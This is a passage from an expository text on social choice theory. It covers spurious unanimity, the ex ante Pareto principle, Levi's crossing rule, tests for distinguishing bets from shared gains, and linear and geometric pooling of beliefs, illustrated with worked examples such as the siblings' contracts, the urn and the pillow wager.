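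In Savage's framework, there is always an event that can replace the wheel. His axioms make beliefs nonatomic, so events can be divided as finely as one likes. Mongin shows that any two people whose beliefs differ at all, and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, will agree spuriously on infinitely many pairs of acts. He suspects, but does not prove, that the same is true of other theories of choice that treat beliefs and desires as separate reasons for acting and allow enough acts.

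### Why the agreement does not compel

Mongin's argument against deferring to spurious unanimity starts from three claims about the aggregator.

1. It should have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred act above the other.
2. The bare fact that individuals prefer an act is not such a reason.
3. It draws its reasons only from the individuals' preferences and from their own reasons for those preferences.

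Claim 3 expresses a kind of individualism, since it forbids the aggregator to bring in considerations of its own. Together with claim 2, it means the aggregator can rely only on the individuals' reasons. Ruth favors contract $a$ because she thinks the station will probably open and rent is better than cash. Tom favors it because he thinks the station probably won't open and cash is better than rent. The aggregator cannot adopt both reasons, and choosing between them would require a principle of arbitration, which claim 3 rules out.

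So the siblings' agreement does not oblige the aggregator to choose $a$, or to choose $b$. Mongin says explicitly that the deliberation has no determinate outcome. The aggregator might still choose $a$ after siding with Ruth's reasons or Tom's, but it would then be acting on those reasons and not on the agreement.

Unlike the impossibility theorem, this argument doesn't assume that the aggregator maximises expected utility. But it does depend on claim 2, which a defender of the usual Pareto principle denies. Mongin supports it with the case of tastes. I may prefer reading to gymnastics, but that doesn't entitle libraries to more money, even if everybody shares my taste. People may also prefer a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. These examples show that a preference can lack authority, but not quite that every preference lacks it until someone gives the reasons behind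 it.

One might also doubt that the conflict between the siblings' reasons matters. Contract $a$ is better if Ruth is right about everything, and also if Tom is right about everything. The conflict matters only to an aggregator that separates beliefs from values and considers that Ruth may be right about the station while Tom is right about how much he needs the cash.

The philosopher Isaac Levi made this separation the basis of a rule for groups. Levi (1997), in *Pareto unanimity and consensus*, an essay that first appeared in 1990, takes up the two-person problem that Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish had posed. Levi's rule crosses every person's belief with every person's utilities. For the two contracts, that gives four evaluations:

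| | Ruth's utilities | Tom's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's belief (60%) | $a$ 5.2, $b$ 4.8 | $a$ 5.8, $b$ 6.2 |
| Tom's belief (30%) | $a$ 4.6, $b$ 5.4 | $a$ 6.4, $b$ 5.6 |

The siblings' actual preferences, on one diagonal, favour $a$, while the crossed evaluations, on the other, favour $b$. Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* explains that Levi's rule lets a group choose an option if it is best under at least one of the beliefs combined with at least one of the utility functions. Both contracts meet this condition, so the rule allows the siblings to sign $b$ even though each of them would rather sign $a$.

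I think the table supports Mongin, at least for the siblings. Whether trains will run is a separate question from how badly Tom needs money, and nothing about the first question gives us a reason to pair Ruth's forecast with her needs.

### A narrower principle

If spurious agreement causes the trouble, an obvious repair is to apply the Pareto principle only to genuine agreement. Mongin formulates this as principle $(*)$: under uncertainty, a unanimous preference is compelling for the aggregator if and only if the individuals agree on both the probability ranking and the utility ranking that underlie it. Ruth and Tom fail this test for the two contracts because they disagree on both rankings. They pass it when choosing between two bets on the same prize if they both want the prize and both think the same bet is more likely to win.

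Principle $(*)$ also avoids the impossibility theorem. The theorem's proof has to apply the Pareto principle to at least one genuine and at least one spurious agreement, so excluding spurious agreements makes the proof fail. Mongin reports that the aggregator can then use rules that make nobody a dictator.

Whether an agreement counts as genuine, though, may depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ruth and Tom both prefer the valuable house (worth 10 to each) to cash (worth 4 to Ruth and 7 to Tom), and this preference seems not to depend on any forecast. But suppose the house's eventual buyer will either convert it into flats or keep it as a family home. Ruth values flats at 12 and a family home at 2, and thinks flats 80% likely. Tom values flats at 2 and a family home at 12, and thinks flats only 20% likely. Each still values the house at 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, but under this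 finer description their agreement is spurious, because it rests on opposite beliefs about what the buyer will do.

The extra detail can also change what an aggregator does. With a 60% chance of the station, the aggregator that added the siblings' utilities kept the house, because keeping was worth 12 and selling 11. In the finer description, the siblings' utilities add up to 14 whether or not the house becomes flats. Keeping is now worth 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so the aggregator sells, although neither sibling has changed their mind about anything.

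Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, call such reversals "flipping" and argue that a group that combines beliefs and utilities separately may keep flipping as it adds information. Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, extends the criticism to Levi's crossing rule. He proves that the only versions of the rule that are stable under refinement ignore the crossed evaluations, and so reduce to ex ante aggregation. He points out that a utility at one level of analysis is a compound of beliefs and utilities at the next.

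That is awkward for anyone who wants to look behind preferences, and there may be no finest level at which to stop. But I don't think it rescues ex ante Pareto. Ex ante aggregation is stable because it takes no account of what a preference consists of. If an aggregator discovers that Ruth wants the house for the flats and Tom wants it for the family, it has learned something relevant, and it seems reasonable for its decision to change. Hild's result does show that an aggregator using principle $(*)$ cannot permanently certify an agreement as genuine.

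### The urn

Mongin rejects his own repair for a reason that doesn't involve conflicting values. Two people and an observer know that an urn contains 10% white balls and 90% black ones. (The percentages are illustrative; Mongin says only that there are "a few" white balls.) Each person draws a ball, looks at it without showing anyone, and puts it back. $E$ is the event that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Each person privately tells the observer how probable they think $E$ is.

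Someone who has drawn a white ball reasons that $E$ is true only if the other person's ball is also white, and so reports 10%. Someone who has drawn a black ball reasons that $E$ is true only if the other ball is also black, and so reports 90%.

Now suppose that both report 10%. They agree that $E$ is improbable, but the observer, who knows how the experiment works, can tell that each of them must be holding a white ball. There are two white balls, two is even, and $E$ is certain. Averaging the reports goes wrong in every case:

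| Balls drawn | Reported probabilities of $E$ | Average | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and white | 10%, 10% | 10% | $E$ is certain |
| White and black | 10%, 90% | 50% | $E$ is impossible |
| Black and black | 90%, 90% | 90% | $E$ is certain |

Both people have reasoned correctly from what they know. But each report reflects evidence that the other person lacks, and the two pieces of evidence together support a conclusion that neither supports alone.

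The same example works for preferences. Suppose the pair can choose between a prize if the number of white balls is odd and the same prize if it is even. After drawing white, both choose "odd". They agree about the probabilities and both think the prize is worth having, so their unanimity is as genuine as principle $(*)$ could require. The observer should still choose "even" for them. Mongin proves more generally that if the aggregator maximises expected utility and the principle applies to any case at all, the aggregator must endorse every unanimous judgement that one event is more probable than its opposite.

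The example doesn't depend on the odd-or-even trick. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a genetic trait found in 1% of newborns and two independent tests for it. Of the babies who test positive on the first test, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on the second, 20% do. A baby who tests positive on both has the trait with probability 98.3%, though the average of the two figures is 45%. Each positive result is far more common among babies with the trait than among the rest, and two such results together outweigh its rarity. If both figures were 20%, two doctors with one test result each would agree that the baby probably doesn't have the trait, but the probability given both results would be about 86%.

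Most people who answered Piccione and Rubinstein's surveys used a simple rule, such as averaging, and only a small minority reached the right conclusion. The surveys offered no payment for correct answers, and the authors claim only that such rules are common, without estimating how common.

The problem disappears if the two people at the urn tell each other their probabilities. Each hears the other report 10%, realises that the other has a white ball, and revises their own probability to 100%. A further exchange changes nothing, and the observer can now safely accept what they agree on. In more complicated cases, one exchange may not be enough. Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges, somebody could construct an example that still misleads the observer, and that only an unlimited sequence would be safe. He connects this with Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people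 started from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, then their current probabilities must be the same.

Aumann's theorem also limits how far the urn example applies to Ruth and Tom. If they have discussed the station thoroughly and still differ, they must have started from different probabilities, and there is no hidden evidence for an aggregator to extract. A defender of ex ante Pareto could therefore answer the urn example by applying the principle only to people who have shared what they know. That restriction would not answer the bridge example, where both groups could know each other's forecasts and still not believe them. But an aggregator that consults its principals one at a time has good reason to ask what each of them has seen before counting their agreement.

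### Opposite reasons without uncertainty

Mongin thinks that spurious unanimity can arise even when everybody knows what will happen. In another version of the bridge story, the bridge is certain to destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. A group he calls the cynics wants the traditional way of life destroyed but dislikes the added convenience, because people who are better off will demand a larger say in politics. The sentimentalists want the convenience and regret the loss of the traditional way of life. If each group values its gain at 5 and its loss at 3, both are 2 better off with the bridge and support it.

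Mongin concludes that the aggregator need not follow this agreement either, because it would have to decide for itself whether the two effects are mostly good or bad. If he is right, his objection applies to the Pareto principle in general, including the ex post version, which most critics of ex ante Pareto want to keep.

I find this case much weaker than the original story, in which one group will be badly surprised. Here the cynics and the sentimentalists know exactly what they will get, and each group will still be glad of the bridge once it is built. An aggregator that adds utilities would also build this second bridge, without using anyone's forecast. People often agree on package deals for opposite reasons (most coalition governments depend on it), and it is hard to see why this should make the agreement worthless. Objecting to the cynics' motives is a different complaint. Mongin concedes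 that his argument from reasons is less sharp than the impossibility theorem, though it applies more widely.

### Objections that do not need disagreement

Two other arguments would count against ex ante Pareto even if everyone had the same beliefs. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) describes two children who will go blind unless a stranger treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable impairment (a utility of 0.8 each). A second would give one child perfect sight (1) and leave the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, so ex ante Pareto favours it.

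But Teresa cares about the worse-off child, and if she knew who was going to be lucky, she would choose the first medicine, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that rationality requires people to choose now what they already know they would choose with full information, and that this requirement overrides ex ante Pareto.

Their argument relies on inequality, but their principle also applies to the siblings' contracts. An aggregator that adds utilities with equal weights values the rent at 6 + 5 = 11 and the cash at 4 + 7 = 11. It would be indifferent between the contracts if it knew the station was coming, and also if it knew it wasn't. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend their principle to such cases, which implies that the aggregator should be indifferent now, even though both siblings strictly prefer $a$. This result depends on the tie, because with unequal weights the aggregator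 would want $a$ in one state and $b$ in the other, and the principle would not apply.

Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, objects to the principle on different grounds, arguing that a person's prospects can depend on how one refers to that person, so it isn't well defined whether one act is better for everyone. Suppose that one of two children, Adam or Bill, carries a gene, but nobody knows which. A drug would raise the carrier's utility by 10 and lower the other child's by 8. Adam and Bill each have an expected gain of 1, but "the carrier" has a gain of 10 and "the non-carrier" a loss of 8, even though these are the same two children. A sequel, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, argues that almost every choice of policy allows many such rival descriptions.

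This is a serious difficulty for a planner who calculates prospects on other people's behalf. It seems less pressing when principals rank the acts themselves, since Ruth knows which sibling she is. It would also affect genuine agreement just as much as spurious unanimity.

### Consent, judgement and paternalism

The case for ex ante Pareto is easiest to see from the siblings' side. They are adults who own the house, have read the news, and have both asked for contract $a$. A trustee who signed $b$ would act against the wishes of everyone concerned, and would have to defend this by saying that one sibling is probably mistaken about the station, possibly without being able to say which.

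Part of this is an appeal to consent, and Mongin mostly accepts it. He distinguishes deciding from preferring, so for him a contract the siblings sign themselves, or a vote in L for the bridge, has an authority that a shared preference lacks. He thinks spurious agreement causes some difficulty for democratic sovereignty, but probably not enough to call it into question. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome (1991) objects to the Pareto principle on similar grounds. He calls it an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects what people prefer with what is good overall. He thinks we should either connect preferences with what ought to come about, as democracy does, or connect each person's good with the general good.

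Another part is respect for people's own judgement. Thoma (2020) describes a form of anti-paternalism that treats the preferences in economic models as constituting a person's interests. On that view, refusing contract $a$ would harm both siblings by definition. But a preference between contracts depends on what a person expects to happen as well as on what they want. If the station doesn't come, contract $a$ pays Ruth in cash, when $b$ would have given her the rent she values more. Her interest was in the rent, and she wanted contract $a$ because she expected to get the rent from it. Giving more weight to Ruth's wants than to her forecast isn't obviously disrespectful to her, and the forecast is about a public fact on which she has no special authority.

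Even so, overruling *both* forecasts is harder to justify than overruling one. An aggregator that puts the station at 45% replaces the opinions of two people who know as much as it does with its own. This makes paternalism a serious objection, and Mongin's argument does not fully answer it, because it shows only that the aggregator is free to disagree.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer the appeal to autonomy in two ways. First, deferring to badly informed preferences may not promote anyone's autonomy. This reply fits the siblings' case well, because an aggregator can predict that they would no longer agree if they were fully informed. If the station comes, Tom will wish they had signed $b$, and if it doesn't, Ruth will. Second, autonomy requires deference only about choices people have a right to make. The medicine belongs to Teresa, so she would not violate Adam's and Bill's autonomy by choosing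 the equal treatment, even if they were adults who preferred the gamble.

The second answer works for the bridge but not for the house. Mongin's international organisation is in much the same position as Teresa, because the money is its own to spend and the people of L have no claim on it just because they agree. The house, however, belongs to Ruth and Tom. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that someone whom each person has charged with pursuing their expected interests may well have good reason to do what they all prefer. A trustee for the siblings could be such a person. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that a public official also has to answer for how benefits end up distributed.

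## Telling bets apart from shared gains

A trustee who will not honour every unanimous preference needs a way to decide which to honour. Economists have proposed several tests, mostly with financial markets in mind, where people trade partly because they disagree about the future.

### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen considering a duel. Suppose each man values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is 90% sure that he will win. Each then expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from the duel, so both want to fight, and ex ante Pareto requires the aggregator to prefer the duel too.

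No single belief about who will win makes the duel good for both men. Each man gains by fighting only if his chance of winning is above five in six, and their chances must add up to 100%. Under any shared belief, their expected utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4, so at least one man is worse off fighting.

The duel is also worse than the siblings' choice between contracts $a$ and $b$. If the siblings shared a belief, one would gain from $a$ exactly what the other lost. But if the two men shared a belief that gave each of them between a one-in-six and a five-in-six chance of winning, both would rather stay at home. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, points out the same feature in a numerical example based on the duel.

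The 2004 paper applies the Pareto principle only where people assign the same probabilities to the relevant events. This restriction excludes the duel, but also many deals that nobody would object to.

### No-betting Pareto

Agnes wants to start a company that would cost $1 million to set up and be worth $10 million if it succeeded. She thinks success is 90% likely but doesn't dare risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, thinks it is only 30% likely. He is risk neutral, meaning that he cares only about how much money he can expect to make on average, and he offers to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Agnes will then gain $4.5 million if the company succeeds and lose nothing if it fails. Barry will gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so by his own estimate his expected gain is 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.65 million.

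Agnes and Barry disagree sharply, but the deal does not depend on it. Both would want it if they shared her belief, or his, or any probability of success above about 18%. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use the case to motivate a test that allows this deal and rules out bets. Let $g$ be the present arrangement and $f$ the proposed one, and call a person *involved* if there is at least one state in which the person is not indifferent between what $f$ and $g$ yield. Then $f$ *no-betting Pareto dominates* $g$ if two conditions hold:

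1. Every involved person strictly prefers $f$ to $g$, judging by their own belief.
2. There is a single belief $p_0$ such that, for every involved person $i$,

$$\sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(f(s)) > \sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(g(s)).$$

The belief $p_0$ has to exist, but nobody has to hold it. The duel meets condition 1 but fails condition 2, as does contract $a$ when compared with contract $b$. The start-up meets both.

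Gilboa and colleagues prove that condition 2 holds exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, there is a state in which the weighted sum of their utilities is higher under $f$ than under $g$. So one can show that a deal fails the condition by finding a single weighting for which no such state exists, without trying every possible belief. The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks a person, and the first player receives whatever that person gains from the deal in that state. Condition 2 means that the first player can randomise over states and expect a positive payoff whichever person the second player picks. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, this is possible unless there are weights that the second player can use as probabilities for picking people, so that the first player's expected payoff is not positive in any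 state.

One set of weights is therefore enough to identify a bet. With equal weights, the men's average utility from the duel is −2 whoever wins, and the average change from the siblings' contracts is zero whether or not the station opens.

This also means that a trustee or regulator who knows everyone's utilities can check condition 2 without knowing their beliefs. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) shows that the check is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve quickly even with many people and states.

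The test gets its name from a result about deals that only move money between the parties. Such a deal can never pass if nobody's wealth initially depends on the state and nobody likes risk for its own sake. Under a shared belief, each party would accept the deal only if it raised their own expected wealth, and it cannot raise everyone's expected wealth while the total stays the same.

A further theorem describes deals that fail condition 2. By accepting such a deal, people reveal something about how their beliefs differ. A bookmaker who knew only their utilities and that they had accepted the deal could design a bet that some of them would take, starting from any riskless position, and charge a fee for arranging it. The bookmaker could not do this with Agnes and Barry's deal, because two people with identical beliefs might also have accepted it.

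### The pillow

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a wager between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe was 90% sure that a certain pillow had a natural filling, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. They bet $100. The only way to find out was to cut the pillow open, so they agreed that the winner would pay $50 for a new one. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

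The *belief-neutral criterion* evaluates such cases under every belief the planner considers reasonable. In the basic version, these beliefs are each person's own and every weighted average of them. For the pillow, they are all the probabilities from 10% to 90%. An arrangement counts as inefficient if it is inefficient under all of these beliefs, and as efficient if it is efficient under all of them.

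In one form of the criterion, the planner adds the parties' utilities with fixed weights. With equal weights, the wager is $50 worse than not betting under every reasonable belief. Weights that favoured Joe strongly enough could make the wager better than not betting under his belief, in which he gains $35 and Bob loses $85.

The other form needs no weights. It classes the wager as inefficient if, for each reasonable belief, some alternative would be better for one person and no worse for the other. The alternative can differ from one belief to the next. Under Joe's belief, it is for Bob to give Joe $80 and leave the pillow alone. Joe then gets $80 instead of an expected $35, and Bob loses $80 instead of an expected $85. At 50%, calling off the bet is enough, because each man would expect to lose $25 from it.

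The pillow wager also fails the no-betting test, but with different consequences for a planner. Suppose Joe and Bob have already agreed to the wager. It is inefficient under the belief-neutral criterion, so the planner has a reason to stop it. Failing the no-betting test removes one argument for the wager but gives the planner no reason to stop it. A change can pass that test only if everyone involved already wants it, and both men want to go ahead. No side payment would persuade them both to stop, because each would have to receive at least $35.

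The belief-neutral criterion can therefore favour something nobody wants. Brunnermeier and colleagues apply it to drivers who agree on the overall accident rate, but each thinks accidents happen to other people, so none of them wears a seat belt. If the planner considers only beliefs that match the agreed rate, a belt is worth wearing for the average driver, and a seat-belt law can count as an improvement.

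In other cases, the criterion is inconclusive. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the pillow is full of poison, and destroying a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society. Destroying it then has an expected benefit of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = $85 under Bob's belief and an expected cost of $35 under Joe's. The wager is neither belief-neutral efficient nor belief-neutral inefficient, and to judge it the planner would have to decide whom to believe.

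### A belief that nobody holds

The two tests can also give opposite verdicts. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart can each keep an income of 2, or they can put everything into a joint project:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail's return | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Bart's return | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. If they thought the three states equally likely, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2, so the project passes the no-betting test. But both are certain that state 3 won't happen. Under every mixture of their beliefs, the project returns 3 in total, which is less than the 4 they would have if they kept their money. By the belief-neutral criterion with equal weights, investing is therefore worse than keeping the money.

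Approving the project because of a state that both investors rule out is strange. Gilboa and colleagues defend the verdict by arguing that at least one investor was certain of something false, and if one can be wrong, both can. They compare beliefs to estimates of an unknown quantity. Measurements of 4.1 and 4.3 metres don't prove that the true length lies between them.

They also concede that the test's result depends on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose we add a state to the duel in which both men receive eternal bliss, worth 100 to each, and which both consider impossible. A belief that gives this state a 10% chance and each man a 45% chance of winning makes the duel worth 10 + 0.45 − 2.25 = 8.2 to both, so the duel passes the test. The parties to a bet therefore have a strong incentive to add such states.

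To repair the no-betting test, Qu (2017) proposes in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* that the hypothetical belief $p_0$ must match the parties' own probabilities for every event on which they all agree. In Qu's version of the pillow story, Alice and Bob agree that there is a 10% chance of goose down, in which case they can resell the pillow and make $30 each. Otherwise, they bet on whether it contains feathers or polyester. The winner gains $10 and the loser loses $100, including the cost of the ruined pillow. Alice thinks polyester is 80% likely and feathers 10%, and Bob thinks the reverse, so each expects to gain $1. The bet passes the no-betting test because a shared belief in a 70% chance of goose down would make it attractive to both. It fails Qu's test because, under any shared belief that keeps goose down at 10%, their combined expected loss is $75.

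The same rule excludes both the state of bliss and Abigail and Bart's project. But it works only if the parties agree exactly. If Abigail gave state 3 one chance in a million and Bart gave it two in a million, Qu's condition would again permit a belief that gives it one chance in three. A usable version would have to keep $p_0$ near the parties' probabilities where those are close, and somebody would have to decide how near. It would also lose the advantage of not having to know what people believe.

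Gayer and colleagues consider a stricter test, *unanimity Pareto*, which requires that everyone involved gain according to each person's beliefs. They motivate it by good faith: nobody should enter a deal that they believe will hurt the other party. Agnes and Barry's deal passes, since both gain whether the chance of success is 90% or 30%. Ada, another founder, has no money to lose but would have to work sixteen hours a day for three years. Suppose this would be as bad for her as losing $3 million. She puts the chance of success at 90%, which makes her half of the profit worth an expected $4.05 million, so she wants to go ahead. Her investor, Babbage, puts it at 30%, which makes her half worth only $1.35 million, so he thinks she is making a mistake. Their deal therefore fails the unanimity test, although it passes the no-betting test.

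Babbage makes money only if the company succeeds, as Ada expects, so he isn't betting against her, though his position may be uncomfortable. Each duellist, by contrast, wins only if the other's forecast is wrong. Unanimity Pareto would rule out deals in which one party thinks the other is making a mistake, including a lot of ordinary employment.

It does have one formal advantage. If one change passes the unanimity test and a second change passes after it, the two together pass as well. The no-betting test lacks this property, as Gayer and colleagues show with two people who are each certain of a different state:

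| | Person 1, state 1 | Person 1, state 2 | Person 2, state 1 | Person 2, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one deal | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| After two deals | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Any shared probability for state 1 between 1/3 and 2/5 justifies the first deal, and any between 3/5 and 2/3 justifies the second. Together, the deals take the parties from the first row to the last, a pure bet that no shared belief justifies. So a regulator who approved deals one at a time could end up approving a bet. Requiring the parties to justify every deal with the same belief would prevent this. Gayer and colleagues also show that a bet cannot be split up this way if each deal only redistributes a fixed amount of money and the parties start from riskless positions.

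All these versions assume that each person has a definite probability for everything. Gilboa and Samuelson later argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original definition may be too narrow for people who do not.

### In defence of betting

The simplest defence of the bet is again consent, since nobody forced Joe or Bob to make it. Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that even libertarians restrict choices that harm others, and that by Joe's own beliefs, Bob stands to lose more than Joe stands to gain. They call this an externality, meaning a harm that one person's choice imposes on someone else, although they admit in a footnote that one of the three disagrees with this use of the word. The dissenter has a point, because externalities usually fall on people who had no say, and Bob agreed to the bet.

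Joe and Bob may also have enjoyed the bet, and Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that a planner could ask them whether they did. If each man's enjoyment were worth more than $25, both would want the bet even if they agreed that each had a 50% chance of winning, and it would pass the no-betting test as entertainment.

A more technical defence is that it may be impossible to tell a bet from an ordinary trade. Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. Both are risk neutral, so they agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't. Gilboa and colleagues point out that the algebra is the same when Alice and Bob have an apple and a banana each, and she trades her banana for his apple because she likes apples twice as much as bananas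 and he likes bananas twice as much as apples.

The same trade can also be insurance. Suppose Ann and Bill both think that expensive oil is 50% likely. Ann heats her house with oil, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her when oil is expensive. Bill works in the oil industry, so a dollar is worth twice as much to him when oil is cheap. They will make the same trade as before, and all their other choices about dollars in the two states will be the same too. But now the trade is good for both of them under a belief they share. A regulator who assumed that a dollar is worth the same to each of them in both states would wrongly class the trade as a bet.

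The economist Darrell Duffie rejected this way of weakening ex ante Pareto in 2014, and Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, list state-dependent utility among the reasons. They report that Yves Sprumont also rejects it and uses only people's ex ante preferences, with the drawback that social decisions no longer maximise expected utility.

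Some theorists go further and regard probabilities and utilities as only parts of a formula that summarises someone's choices. On that view, there is no real difference between Ann's trade and Alice's. Gilboa and colleagues find the view coherent but hard to maintain in practice. People ask experts how likely something is and accuse one another of wishful thinking, but nobody consults an expert on whether to prefer apples. This is a good reason to think beliefs and tastes are different. But a regulator who can see only the trade would still have to ask Ann how she heats her house to learn which of the two motivated it.

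Bets can also have useful side effects. Someone who hopes to profit from a disagreement has a reason to investigate, and people who only want to insure themselves can learn some of what the investigator finds from market prices. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept this, and we can use their criterion to weigh this benefit against the harms of speculation, such as excessive investment during a bubble.

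None of the 2014 papers concludes that governments should ban betting. Gilboa and colleagues suggest a milder rule, at least for large financial deals, under which the parties might have to show a regulator a single belief that leaves none of them worse off, using utility functions from an approved list. They find the case most compelling for institutions that manage other people's money. A pension fund that earned half the market return could hardly justify the result by saying it had adopted an unusually optimistic belief on its members' behalf.

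## Combining beliefs and values separately

A test for bets can rule out a deal, but it doesn't rank the alternatives. An aggregator that has to choose among many acts needs a belief and a utility function, and economists have proposed several rules for building them. None of these rules satisfies the full ex ante Pareto principle, so each overrides some preference that every principal shares.

A small change to the siblings' contracts provides a test case. Contract $a$ pays rent if the station is coming and cash if it isn't, and contract $b$ does the reverse. Suppose the company adds a bonus to $b$ that is worth 0.1 to each sibling whatever happens. Both still prefer $a$, Ruth by 5.2 to 4.9 and Tom by 6.4 to 5.7. But the rent is worth 11 to the two of them together, and so is the cash. An aggregator that adds their utilities with equal weights therefore values $a$ at 11 and $b$ with the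 bonus at 11.2, whether or not the station opens. It chooses $b$ whatever probability it assigns to the station opening.

### Averaging both

In their 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto principle only for acts whose odds nobody disputes. They call an act a *lottery* if all the principals assign the same probability to each outcome it might yield. A bet on a fair wheel is a lottery in this sense, but the siblings' contracts aren't. Under the *restricted Pareto condition*, if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the aggregator. When everyone, including the aggregator, maximises subjective expected utility as in Savage's theory, this condition holds if and only if

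$$u_0 = \sum_i w_i u_i \quad\text{and}\quad p_0 = \sum_i v_i p_i, \quad\text{with } \sum_i v_i = 1,$$

apart from the choice of zero for $u_0$. The second formula is *linear pooling*. The weights on utilities need not match the weights on beliefs, so an aggregator can lean on Ruth's forecasts while giving priority to Tom's needs.

The formula for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, applied to lotteries. The formula for beliefs is more surprising, since the condition mentions only acts on whose odds people agree, and yet it restricts what the aggregator may believe where they disagree. For the siblings, the proof goes like this:

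1. Take any event that both siblings think exactly 50% likely. They are indifferent between getting a prize if it happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. The aggregator must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event 50%.
2. Now suppose Ruth gives 60% to each of two events, $E$ and $F$, and Tom gives 30% to each, but the aggregator gives 50% to $E$ and 40% to $F$. Because beliefs are nonatomic, there is another event whose probability, for all three of them, is halfway between their probabilities for "$E$" and for "not $F$". For Ruth that is halfway between 60% and 40%, and for Tom halfway between 30% and 70%, so both give it 50%. The aggregator gives it 55%, which contradicts the first step. The aggregator's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the siblings' probabilities for it.
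3. Mixing events in this way averages all three probabilities at once, so the dependence must be linear. Everyone gives 100% to an event that is certain, so the weights add up to one.

The theorem does not require the weights to be positive. An aggregator with a weight of 1.5 on Ruth's belief and −0.5 on Tom's would put the station at 75%. Excluding negative weights and dictators requires further conditions.

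If no weight is negative, one can work out which agreements such an aggregator respects. Substituting both formulas into its expected utility gives

$$EU_0(a) = \sum_i \sum_j w_i v_j \sum_s p_j(s)\,u_i(a(s)).$$

So the aggregator evaluates an act with each person's utilities under each person's belief, and adds up the results. For the siblings, these are the four cells of the table for Levi's rule. Their actual preferences correspond to only two of the cells, and in the sweetened case the other two outweigh them. But if an act is better in all four cells, the aggregator must prefer it. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* shows that aggregating beliefs and tastes separately is equivalent to a related condition, which counts unanimity only if it holds under the beliefs that society could consider reasonable.

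Gilboa and colleagues had a political reason to look for a positive result. If aggregation were impossible, a ruling party might feel excused from representing anyone but its own voters.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that people can also agree on a *probability* for opposite reasons. Everyone may be confident that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy, some because they think the government's advisers predicted this and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The restricted condition makes this agreement binding, just as it would bind the observer at the urn to the two reports of 10%.

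### Learning after averaging

Linear pooling also conflicts with Bayesian updating. Suppose two advisers give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Both then see a test result that is 80% likely if the hypothesis is true and 20% likely if it is false, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four.

An aggregator that averages first starts at 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The result raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If the advisers update first, the first adviser's odds of 9 to 1 become 36 to 1 (a probability of 0.97), and the second's odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9 (0.31). The average is then 0.64. To get 0.80, the aggregator would have to give more weight to the first adviser, who had thought the result more likely.

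The gap can cost the aggregator money. Before the test, it considers $80 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the hypothesis is true, with the $80 refunded if the result doesn't appear. If the result does appear and the aggregator averages the advisers' new opinions, it will sell the ticket for $64, a loss of $16. A bookmaker can make the loss certain by also offering a bet that pays the aggregator $8 if the result appears and costs it $8 if not. The aggregator will accept because it thinks the result is 50% likely, and it will end up $8 poorer either way.

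### Geometric pooling

*Geometric pooling* raises each principal's probability for a state to the power of that principal's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that they add up to one:

$$p_0(s) \;\propto\; p_1(s)^{v_1} \times \dots \times p_n(s)^{v_n}, \quad\text{with } \sum_i v_i = 1.$$

With equal weights, the advisers' odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 give pooled odds of 1 to 1, and the test result raises these to 4 to 1. If the advisers update first, their odds become 36 to 1 and 4 to 9, which also give pooled odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. The order doesn't matter because shared evidence multiplies everyone's probability for a state by the same factor $L(s)$. In the pool, that factor appears as $L(s)^{v_1 + \dots + v_n}$, which equals $L(s)$ because the weights sum to 1.

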